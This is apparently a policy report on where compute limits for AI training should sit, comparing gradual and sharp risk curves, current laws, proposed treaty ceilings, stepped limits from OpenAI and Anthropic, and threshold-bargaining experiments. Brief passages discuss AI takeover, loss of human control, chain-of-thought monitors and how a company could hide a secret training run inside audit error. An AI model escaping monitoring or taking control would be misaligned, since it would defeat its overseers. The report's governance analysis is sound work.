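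The first three factors determine *q*. If 100 groups each make two attempts a year, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, then *q* is about 2%. If the model becomes available to 1,000 such groups, for example because its weights are published, *q* rises to 18%, assuming the attempts are independent. If better defences, such as patches for vulnerable software, halve the chance of success for the original 100 groups, *q* falls to 1%. Neither change requires any training compute.

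Defences can lower the whole curve in this way, or they can raise a threshold by making an attack harder, so that only a more capable model can carry it out. On Ho and colleagues' scale, making an attack 0.39 more difficult would raise its threshold tenfold. Attackers with better tools could lower it again.

How much a single defence reduces total risk depends on the shape of the curve. In the dominant case, a defence that cut the yearly risk of the 10^28 capability from 10% to 0.5% would reduce total risk at that scale from 11.3% to 2.0%, and the practical threshold would disappear. In the spread case, an equally effective defence against one of the five dangers would reduce the final total only from 9.6% to 7.9%. Murray and colleagues expect risk models to help find the bottlenecks where a defence would reduce risk the most. If a few capabilities dominate, looking for those bottlenecks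 could matter as much as choosing a compute limit.

How much danger a new model adds also depends on what other models are available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concluded that Beam's contribution to the risk of biological weapons was immaterial, partly because comparable models were already widely available and partly because of real-world obstacles. This is a reasonable way to judge one release, provided the tests are good, but it can miss a rising total if every developer compares its model only with those already available. Ten releases that each raise the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points together raise it by 2 points.

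### Not knowing where a sharp threshold is

Uncertainty about where a threshold lies can also make expected risk rise smoothly with compute. Suppose danger begins at a single sharp threshold, and its possible locations follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on 10^27 FLOP with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If yearly risk is zero below the threshold and 9.6% above it, the expected yearly risk at a given level of compute is 9.6% multiplied by the chance that this level is past the threshold.

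| Compute (FLOP) | Chance of having passed the threshold | Expected yearly risk | Known gradual rise around 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10^26 | 16% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 10^27 | 50% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 10^28 | 84% | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| 10^29 | 98% | 9.4% | 9.5% |

The last column repeats the figures for five clustered capabilities that rise gradually. The two risk columns are nearly the same, but they describe very different situations. At 10^27, a known gradual rise gives an actual risk of 4.9% a year, while the 4.8% for a sharp threshold in an unknown place is the average of two possible risks, zero and 9.6%.

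Averaging expert opinions can have the same effect. If five experts each expect a single jump in risk to 9.6%, but place it at 10^25, 10^26, 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP, their average forecast rises through 1.9%, 3.8%, 5.8%, 7.7% and 9.6%. This is almost identical to the spread case, although each expert expects only one jump. Murray and colleagues combine experts' estimates by repeated random sampling, which gives a full distribution of possible risks. Publishing that distribution, rather than only its average, would preserve the experts' disagreement.

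Better knowledge would eventually let us distinguish a sharp threshold from a gradual rise in danger. If the threshold is sharp, locating it more precisely makes the expected risk curve steeper. With a standard deviation of a quarter of an order of magnitude in the threshold's estimated location, instead of a whole one, nearly all of the rise would fall between 3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP. If the danger rises gradually, further research will not make the expected curve steeper than the actual rise.

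The gradual and sharp worlds also differ in the risk of the next increase in compute. In a gradual world, developers who increase compute by half an order of magnitude can expect a moderate increase in danger, perhaps with some smaller accidents as a warning. In the sharp world of the table, developers at 10^25 who knew they had not yet passed the threshold would have a 5% chance of passing it in the next half order of magnitude. The chance would be 18% at 10^26 and 38% at 10^27. It would rise with each safe step because the threshold would have to be somewhere ahead.

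In practice, developers might not know that they were still below the threshold. A year without a catastrophe at 10^27 would lower the chance that they had already passed it only from 50% to about 47%, because most years would be safe even above the threshold. Researchers could learn much more by testing the capabilities themselves, but only if they had correctly identified which capability creates the threshold.

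## What do existing and proposed compute limits assume about where danger begins?

People who write laws and treaties can't wait for someone to measure how risk changes with training compute, so they have chosen thresholds without that measurement. These range from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP. Some mark where governments should start paying attention, and others mark where training should stop. Hardly any are based on an estimate of where danger begins.

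### Laws that single out the largest models

The compute thresholds in current law trigger scrutiny but don't prohibit anything. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though it can contest the classification. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a model qualifies by comparison with other models rather than by reaching a fixed level of capability.

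President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their training plans and safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, which was above any model publicly known at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP. The order therefore assumed that risk depends on the kind of model as well as the compute used to train it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

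California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adopts the 10^26 figure but also counts compute used in later fine-tuning. It requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and puts its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, groups both with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws.

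If danger had begun at 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, three years of methods improving threefold a year would have lowered that point to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and sixfold annual improvement would have lowered it to about 5 × 10^23. But a threshold meant to pick out the leading models has to rise as developers train larger ones, so the same number can't serve both purposes for long. The EU's figure is at least easy to change, since the Commission can update it without a full vote of the European Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

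Amodei wants the law to go further. Anthropic's proposal would require a qualified third party to test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyber attack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Because the tests would identify dangerous models, the threshold, which his essay leaves open, need not mark the point where danger begins.

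### Proposed bans

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Andrea Miotti (2023) drafted one of the first treaties to ban large training runs. The draft sets a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP and a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. The name "Danger Threshold" is misleading, because training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as 10^21 FLOP, and above that threshold states would only have to make developers follow safeguards such as security requirements and outside audits.

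The treaty text does not explain how either number was derived. It calls both "imperfect proxies", says the compute needed for a dangerous system is expected to fall, and requires states to review the limits at least once a year. It also bans human-level AI and superintelligence at any amount of compute, which would be unnecessary if the 10^24 FLOP limit reliably prevented them. Above that limit, the treaty bans possessing and using systems as well as developing them, so GPT-4, which took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train by outside estimates, would have become illegal.

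Two years later, *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and others, put the ban at 10^27 and licensing at 10^25, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. The limit had risen a thousandfold, although under the earlier treaty such limits were expected to fall. Better methods can't explain a rise. The new figure was about twice the estimated compute of Grok-3, one of the largest models of early 2025, which suggests the aim was now to stop the next generation of models and leave existing ones alone.

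Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, proposed the same pair of numbers in 2025. He wants governments to block AI that is general, autonomous and smarter than people, while developers keep building powerful tools. On this view, danger comes from the combination of those three traits, and a compute ceiling is a rough way to prevent AI that has all of them.

Both 2025 plans also limit processing speed, to 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* and 10^20 FLOP/s in Aguirre's proposal. If these limits apply to the cluster that does the training, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about four months under Aguirre's proposal and more than three years under *A Narrow Path*. A developer unwilling to train for longer than a year would have to stop at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP under *A Narrow Path*, even if its limit on total training compute were higher.

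*How to Catch a GPU* also attributes a strict limit of 10^25 to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. But where that paper discusses thresholds, it mentions 10^25 only as an example of a figure that regulatory proposals cite as a trigger for closer scrutiny. It suggests that a panel of experts should regularly revise the limit and include a substantial safety margin because capability tests are imprecise.

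The lowest recent ceiling comes from MIRI, whose estimate of algorithmic progress was the highest of those discussed earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

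| Law or proposal | Scrutiny, licensing or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None |
| US executive order (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | None |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | None |
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^21 | 10^24 |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^22 | 10^24 |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^25 | 10^27 |

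### MIRI's driver in the fog

MIRI is unusual in explaining its compute thresholds at length. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI starts from the view that the world should have the most advanced AI it can get without substantially increasing catastrophic risk. On this view, setting the ceiling too low wastes a great deal of value, and setting it too high is very dangerous.

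Nobody knows how high a compute limit can safely be, because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws don't help much, because they predict only loss and hold only while methods and data stay fixed. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible only after a halt stops methods and data from improving.

The leading models may also be close to some of the abilities that worry MIRI. Developers had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would substantially help novices with biological weapons, and AI seemed to be speeding up research inside the companies. Tests are too unreliable to show how close the models are to these abilities.

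MIRI concludes that the world should be cautious because so little is known about where danger begins. In the same way, a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead, but has almost no idea how far away it is, should slam on the brakes.

MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would do more than halt AI development at its current level, because it is well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and neither was at the frontier. A run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. MIRI sets the ceiling this low mainly as a precaution. It hopes that danger becomes unacceptable only above the level of the best existing models, but it doesn't know how far above. A secondary reason is that the compute needed to reach a dangerous level is falling. MIRI imagined an agreement taking effect one to two years later, by which time a run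 of 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model.

By MIRI's figures, even a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP may not be low enough to keep new models below the frontier of 2025. Scher's best guess for catch-up progress was a factor of 20 a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP after two years would match a run of 4 × 10^26 at the start, which is about twice the estimated compute of GPT-4.5. At the other rate MIRI cites, a factor of three a year, it would match a run of only 9 × 10^24. Over two years, the choice of rate therefore matters more than the choice between a ceiling of 10^24 and one of 10^25.

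MIRI acknowledges that its thresholds are gambles. The first gamble is that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins. Inspectors would check that monitored runs used only those methods. Nobody would monitor runs below 10^22 FLOP, so the second gamble is that this amount isn't enough even with methods developed in secret. If 10^24 FLOP is only just too little with the existing methods, 10^22 would be enough once secret research had made training a hundred times as efficient. That would take about four years if efficiency tripled every year and 20 months if it rose sixteenfold every year, though the agreement's restrictions on research should slow it down.

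Practical concerns also affect where limits are set. MIRI chose 10^22 partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident. It would ban unmonitored clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and 16 of these chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24. MIRI concedes that a higher ceiling would be easier to enforce, because a cluster of 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 1,000, but gives this little weight.

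### If there is no cliff

The driver in the story knows there is a cliff but not how far away it is, whereas it is disputed whether training compute has any threshold at which danger begins.

The invented risk curves from the start of this report can help test how much it matters whether risk begins at a threshold or rises gradually. Suppose a sharp threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the four tenfold steps between 10^24 and 10^28 FLOP, and that crossing it raises the yearly risk from zero to 8%. Each step then adds an average of 2 percentage points, a quarter of 8, which is the same as on the gradual curve. A government that had to set one permanent ceiling, and cared only about average risk, would have the same reason to stop in either case.

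If going over the cliff meant certain extinction, each step would add 25 percentage points to the risk. Much of the argument's force therefore comes from how bad extinction would be, and a long, steep slope to the same outcome would justify nearly as much caution. Scher and colleagues argue similarly that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and they point out that governments act on risks hundreds of times less likely.

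Someone with a low enough tolerance for risk, such as the UK nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, will also stop early when risk rises gradually. On the hypothetical gradual curve, where risk starts to rise at 10^24 FLOP, a developer would reach that limit after increasing compute by about 1%. The ceiling would therefore be at about 10^24, even though risk never jumps. But justifying this ceiling requires an argument about what AI is worth. Nobody would cross a threshold into catastrophe for any benefit, whereas when risk rises gradually, a person who expects AI to cure diseases can reasonably accept more of it than one who doesn't.

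If risk rises continuously with compute, the weakest part of MIRI's argument is the advice to stop before seeing any sign of danger, because developers could proceed slowly, watch for increasing risk and turn back. MIRI has some answers that don't depend on a threshold. Tests of danger are poor, a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists, and an agreement takes time to work. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, two years of negotiation are equivalent to a 576-fold increase in compute, or almost three orders of magnitude. Governments would have to start negotiating that far below the level of compute at which they wanted to stop.

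Even if danger has no sudden threshold, there is still a case for preparing a compute ceiling early, and for setting it low if the possible harm is extinction or the tolerance for risk is very small. But not knowing where danger begins doesn't by itself justify a low ceiling. If dangers grow gradually and give usable warnings, a higher ceiling that governments could quickly lower might be better than a very low one imposed in advance.

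### Why larger models stay legal

MIRI's agreement lets people keep using existing models, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4.5, trained with an estimated 2 × 10^26 FLOP, would stay legal, but a new model trained with a hundredth of that compute would not, which makes no sense if the rule is read as a claim about how danger varies with compute.

The exemption for existing models makes more sense if the limit is a rule about unknown models, because people have used the existing ones for months or years without a catastrophe and nobody has used the next one. MIRI wrote that the frontier models of the time weren't yet dangerous "in the relevant sense", by which it meant superintelligence or something similarly unacceptable. Scher and colleagues expect that humanity could probably survive disasters from misuse, such as engineered pandemics, but not a takeover by AI.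 In the terms of the last section, MIRI focuses on the extinction curve and leaves most of the other curve to other policies. The exemption also preserves the benefits of current models, which makes the agreement easier to accept.

However, the exemption weakens the argument that even a small risk is too much. If risk rises gradually from 10^24 FLOP, and an annual risk of even 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, then the larger exempted models are already too dangerous to keep. MIRI can justify exempting them only if serious danger begins at some larger scale.

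The longer the agreement is delayed, the more models it would also exempt. MIRI made its judgement about the models of 2025, but an agreement that took effect now would also exempt Claude Mythos Preview, which can complete a simulated network attack on its own. Owners could keep post-training exempted models with up to 10^23 FLOP. That is 1% of the compute used to train a 10^25 FLOP model, about the usual share for fine-tuning when Heim and Koessler wrote, so it leaves considerable room to draw out new abilities.

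### Rules about shares, age and risk

Several proposals from the second half of 2026 drop the fixed compute figure. The most detailed come from a forecasting group whose members disagree about whether aggressive limits would already be worthwhile. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for American regulators:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, which would leave none for training.
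- **Minimum shares.** At least 70%, for example, would go to outside customers and 25% to safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety work, so that secretly improving their models with it would help their competitors too.
- **An age limit.** Companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
- **A maximum risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's operations, and the company would have to stay below a limit.

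Minimum shares slow progress but don't limit how far it can go. Under the example figures, a company can still use 5% of its computing power to develop new capabilities. If its total computing power grew fourfold a year, that 5% would equal all of its original computing power after about 26 months.

AI Futures Project ties the start of strict limits to what AI can do. It is confident that strict limits would be good from roughly the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. It expects the greatest danger later, as AI accelerates its own development, and therefore considers a constant share second best, because most of the time gained comes while models are still fairly weak.

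AI Futures Project considers a maximum risk the ideal rule, because it limits danger directly and rewards a company for using safer but less efficient methods. Its example limits each company to an existential risk below 1% a month. Three companies at that limit would together create a 30% risk each year if their risks were independent, nearly four times the top of the invented curves. AI Futures Project calls the figure enormously high and contrasts it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. It chose 1% because it doubts that the United States could do much better alone while staying ahead of China, so the figure is little guide to how much risk would be acceptable.

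The rule also depends on numbers that nobody can yet estimate well. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could press for high ones to punish a company it disliked. Auditors can check shares of computing power much more easily, and a compute ceiling has the same advantage over a capability test.

### Limits relative to people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold should depend on whether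 people can still monitor what models are doing.

On this view, danger begins where AI exceeds people's ability to understand and oversee it. The limit could rise as safety techniques improved and human capabilities grew, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. A compute ceiling, by contrast, has to fall over time to keep the same abilities out of reach.

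OpenAI gave no number, but suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity is another way of expressing the pretraining loss, which OpenAI had begun to publish. Loss is practical for this purpose because a developer can watch it during training and stop the run when it reaches a limit. That is later than a compute count allows, but earlier than most tests of the finished model. But a loss of 0.70 doesn't show how much smarter than people a model is, or whether anyone can monitor it. The other evaluations would have to show that, and OpenAI has yet to specify them.

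### A limit on speed

Amodei announced Anthropic's plan the same day, in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". The plan includes the 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help develop its successors. Amodei recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, and said Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time.

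He is worried about acceleration, and a waiting period slows it most when it is fastest. If a new generation takes four months to build, a 14-day wait adds at most 12% to that time. If AI had cut the build time to two weeks, the same wait could double it. With a 14-day wait, each new model could contribute to a better one at most 26 times a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce that to four to six times, and the nine-month rule from AI Futures Project would reduce it to fewer than two. Older models could keep working on research during each wait, so progress would continue.

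Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company used the time to improve security and alignment, and moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects that included alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Starting the run therefore depends on the state of the company's safeguards, regardless of the run's size.

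Neither measure requires knowing where danger begins. A waiting period could weaken the feedback loop whether or not acceleration has become self-sustaining. It would do much less about a single training run that suddenly produced a dangerous ability, because it only delays the new model's use in research.

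## What does a single ceiling achieve under each answer?

A single ceiling works best if danger begins at a sharp threshold and everyone knows where it is. Governments can then set the limit just below the threshold and remove nearly all the danger, while developers give up only training runs that few people would want. If danger rises gradually with compute, any ceiling leaves some danger and blocks some benefits, and there is no obvious place to set it.

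### Setting the number

If risk rises gradually with compute, the best ceiling is where the added benefit of larger runs equals the added expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at 10^24 FLOP the annual benefit rises at a rate of 10 units per order of magnitude of compute, and that this rate halves with each further order. Each order also adds 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe that would do 100 units of harm, which is 2 units of expected harm a year. The rate of benefit falls to 2 after log₂ 5, or about 2.3, orders of magnitude, so the best ceiling is about 10^26.3, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

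If a catastrophe would do 200 units of harm, each order of magnitude of compute adds 4 units of expected harm, and the ceiling drops to about 10^25.3. In this example, every doubling of the harm from a catastrophe lowers the ceiling tenfold. The slope of the risk curve affects the ceiling in the same way, so misjudging it by a factor of ten would move the ceiling by 3.3 orders of magnitude.

Now suppose that risk is zero up to 10^27 FLOP and then jumps to 8% a year. All runs beyond 10^27 together add only 1.8 units of benefit a year. Crossing the threshold adds 8 units of expected harm a year if a catastrophe does 100 units of harm, and 16 if it does 200, so the ceiling belongs just below 10^27 in both cases. The same is true for any catastrophe that does more than about 23 units of harm.

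The table adds a staircase, in which risk jumps by 2 points at 10^25 and again at each further order of magnitude.

| Cost of a catastrophe (units) | Best ceiling, gradual rise | Best ceiling, sharp threshold | Best ceiling, staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10^27.3 | just below 10^27 | just below 10^27 |
| 100 | 10^26.3 | just below 10^27 | just below 10^26 |
| 200 | 10^25.3 | just below 10^27 | just below 10^25 |
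| 400 | 10^24.3 | just below 10^27 | just below 10^25 |

If risk rises gradually, where to set the ceiling is therefore partly a value judgement. Two governments could accept the same evidence and still want limits ten times apart because one counts the loss of future generations, or expects more from AI in medicine. Koessler and colleagues list three such judgements behind any acceptable level of risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to make these judgements. If a sharp threshold exists but nobody knows where it is, the risk averaged over its possible locations can rise as smoothly as on a gradual curve, so the ceiling again depends on values.

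Governments that want different ceilings can still agree on one. In the example, one government puts the cost at 100 units and wants a ceiling of 10^26.3, and another puts it at 200 and wants 10^25.3. Their preferred ceilings would give them net benefits of 6.9 and 3.4 units. If they settle halfway, at 10^25.8, the first loses about 0.2 units a year and the second about 0.3, so either would do far better to accept the compromise than to hold out and end up with no limit.

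### One ceiling or several limits?

When dangers begin at different scales, a single ceiling has to be below the scale where the first danger severe enough to outweigh the benefits of further scaling begins. That can be wasteful if only a few models pose that danger. Suppose models trained on biological sequences become dangerous at 10^25 FLOP and all others at 10^27. In the example above, a single ceiling just below 10^25 preserves 7.2 units of benefit a year, while one just below 10^27 would preserve 12.6 but doesn't prevent the first danger. If models trained on biological sequences provide a tenth of the benefits, limiting them to just below 10^25 and all others to just below 10^27 preserves 12.1 units and prevents both dangers.

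Separate limits are harder to enforce than a single ceiling. A limit for one kind of data requires someone to inspect the training data, while a single ceiling requires only a count of compute. A general model might also learn dangerous biology from ordinary textbooks and papers, which no rule about biological sequences would catch. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it is trained, so limits on capability can govern who may use a finished model but cannot prevent its creation.

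A single ceiling also covers dangers that nobody has thought of, which a list of separate limits would miss. Separate limits also give people category boundaries to argue over. MIRI, which favours a very low ceiling, would still allow exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, so inspectors would have to decide whether a large model was really for driving cars.

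Stepped limits instead let developers pass each limit once they have the safeguards for the next stage. Amodei (2026) gives a reason to prefer this approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In the example, safeguards that halved the slope of the risk curve would raise the best ceiling tenfold. A permanent ceiling gives developers little reason to invest in such safeguards, because they still couldn't use more compute.

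Amodei wants the law to work partly this way. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that one of his five principles for legislation would let authorities stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without safety and security to match.

Pachocki's plan for common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements is also stepped. His example of a milestone that would let developers pass a limit is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal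 doesn't define the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A common limit also requires measurements that are comparable across developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than they are, because Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does.

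The main danger of stepped limits is that someone will approve a safeguard that doesn't work. Suppose this leads regulators to raise the ceiling to 10^27.3, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units. The world then ends up about 0.6 units a year worse off than at the best ceiling if risk rises gradually, and about 7.6 units a year worse off if there is a sharp threshold at 10^27. Stepped limits therefore suit a gradual curve better, because a mistake does less harm and regulators can reverse the step.

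A single ceiling is probably the better starting point for governments that distrust one another, because it is the easiest to check. They could add a lower ceiling for training on a few kinds of specialised data that inspectors can recognise, and allow more compute only when all of them accept the evidence that a safeguard works.

### Bargaining over an uncertain threshold

The shape of the curve also affects whether governments would keep to an agreement. The closest experimental evidence comes from research on climate change, which raises the same question of whether danger grows gradually or begins at a threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, had 300 students at a German university play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought paid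 €0.05 to each player in the group, so buying a cheap chip lost the buyer money but benefited the group overall. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

A third of the groups faced no threshold. In another third, every player lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. In the rest, the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200, which a computerised wheel picked after everyone had bought their chips.

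Groups with no threshold bought an average of 49 chips, although 100 would have been best for the group. Groups with the known threshold bought an average of 151, and eight of the ten avoided the loss. Groups with the uncertain threshold bought an average of 77, although 200 would have been best. Nine of these ten groups bought too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance.

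The collapse follows from each player's incentives. If a group is buying exactly the 150 chips it needs, a player who buys one expensive chip fewer saves €0.95 but triggers the €15 loss. If the group is buying 200 chips and the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200, the same saving raises the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which costs €0.15 on average. Everyone then has a reason to buy a little less, and the group's total falls until it no longer protects anyone. With a known threshold, each player wants to contribute as long as the others do, which economists call a coordination game. With no threshold or a very uncertain one, each player gains by contributing less whatever the others do, which is a prisoners' dilemma.

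In this game, contributing pays only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

*X* / (*c* − *b*)

where *X* is the loss from the disaster, *c* is the cost of an expensive chip and *b* is what each chip returns to its buyer. That gives 15/0.95, or about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction by comparing five ranges with the same average, using 500 students.

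| Threshold (chips) | Groups that avoided the disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, the others with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain, one with a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation broke down when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the formula predicted. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be reduced cooperation much less. In an earlier paper, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups with a known threshold cooperated just as well when they didn't know the size of the loss.

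### How far the experiments carry over to AI

If these results apply to AI, research that locates a threshold would help an agreement more than research on how bad a catastrophe would be. But modestly narrowing the uncertainty about the threshold might not help at all. Cooperation failed even when the threshold was known to lie within 7% of the average, and proposed compute ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand.

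That comparison may be too pessimistic, because the amount of uncertainty that cooperation can survive depends on the stakes. If the loss in the game had been €95 instead of €15, the formula would have predicted cooperation even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. A government that expected AI to cause extinction beyond some threshold would have far more to lose than the players did, and might hold back even if its estimate of the threshold were uncertain by several orders of magnitude. But it would have to believe that the threshold exists, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players always knew whether there was one.

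They also knew that every value in the range was equally likely, whereas nobody knows the probabilities for AI. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that groups did especially badly when they didn't know the probabilities. But *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that other research found no significant difference, so it is unclear how much worse not knowing them makes the case of AI.

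The game also differs from a compute threshold in that contributions add up, so generous players can make up for selfish ones. A compute threshold depends on the largest run, so one developer can cross it however much the others hold back. This makes each developer's restraint more important, but once someone has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP safely or in secret, their rivals have less reason to stay below that size. The benefits of a large run also go mostly to whoever trains the model. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026).

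Governments also negotiate repeatedly, while Barrett and Dannenberg's players made one decision. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round game played by 240 people in groups of six. If a group failed to reach the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew they had to contribute $120 in total, and others knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range.

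| Information about the threshold | Average group contribution | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

Only the narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half. With ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30% and 70% was not statistically significant, and only two of the ten groups with the narrower warning contributed the $132 needed to be completely safe. Late information can apparently revive cooperation if it is very precise, but not reliably. Governments waiting for evidence of where AI becomes dangerous should therefore not assume that the evidence will lead to an agreement.

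Treaties can also include penalties, which these games did not. When a small breach brings no natural penalty, Barrett and Dannenberg conclude, negotiators have to create one. They suggest trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In the game with the widest range, a fine of just over €0.80 for each expensive chip a player didn't buy would have made it worthwhile to buy all 20 chips, as long as the others did so. Governments could likewise turn an arbitrary compute limit into a real threshold for developers by severely penalizing those who cross it, even if the danger rises gradually.

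### Small violations

If a developer exceeds the ceiling by 20%, the yearly risk rises by 0.16 percentage points on the gradual curve in the first example. If a catastrophe does 100 units of harm and the ceiling is at its best level, the benefits of the larger run almost cancel the expected harm. This is unfair, because the developer gets most of the benefits while other people bear most of the risk, but the world as a whole is hardly worse off.

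Repeated violations are more serious. If the first violation exceeded the ceiling by 20% and each later one exceeded the previous one by 20%, thirteen violations would raise the real limit more than tenfold and add 2 points to the yearly risk.

If risk begins at a sharp threshold, the effect of a violation depends on how far the ceiling is below that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^27 FLOP. If the ceiling is 5 × 10^26, a run 20% over the limit adds no risk. If the ceiling is 9 × 10^26, the same excess crosses the threshold and raises the risk from zero to 8%. A safety margin is therefore worth having. In this example, setting the ceiling at half the threshold gives up only about 0.4 units of benefit a year, which is worthwhile if it removes more than a 5% chance of a violation that crosses the threshold.

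The two answers require different enforcement. If risk rises gradually, a fine that grows with the amount of compute over the ceiling roughly matches the harm. If risk jumps at a threshold, inspectors need the power to stop a run before it reaches that threshold, because no later fine could make up for a catastrophe. MIRI notes, though, that developers are less likely to cross a compute limit by accident than a capability limit.

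It is uncertain how large a violation could stay hidden. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose audited accounts of all the compute a company uses, and argue that robust auditing could limit errors in these accounts to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. But that 6% applies to the company's total compute, so a company that performs 10^28 FLOP a year could hide 6 × 10^26, enough for a secret training run at six times a ceiling of 10^26.

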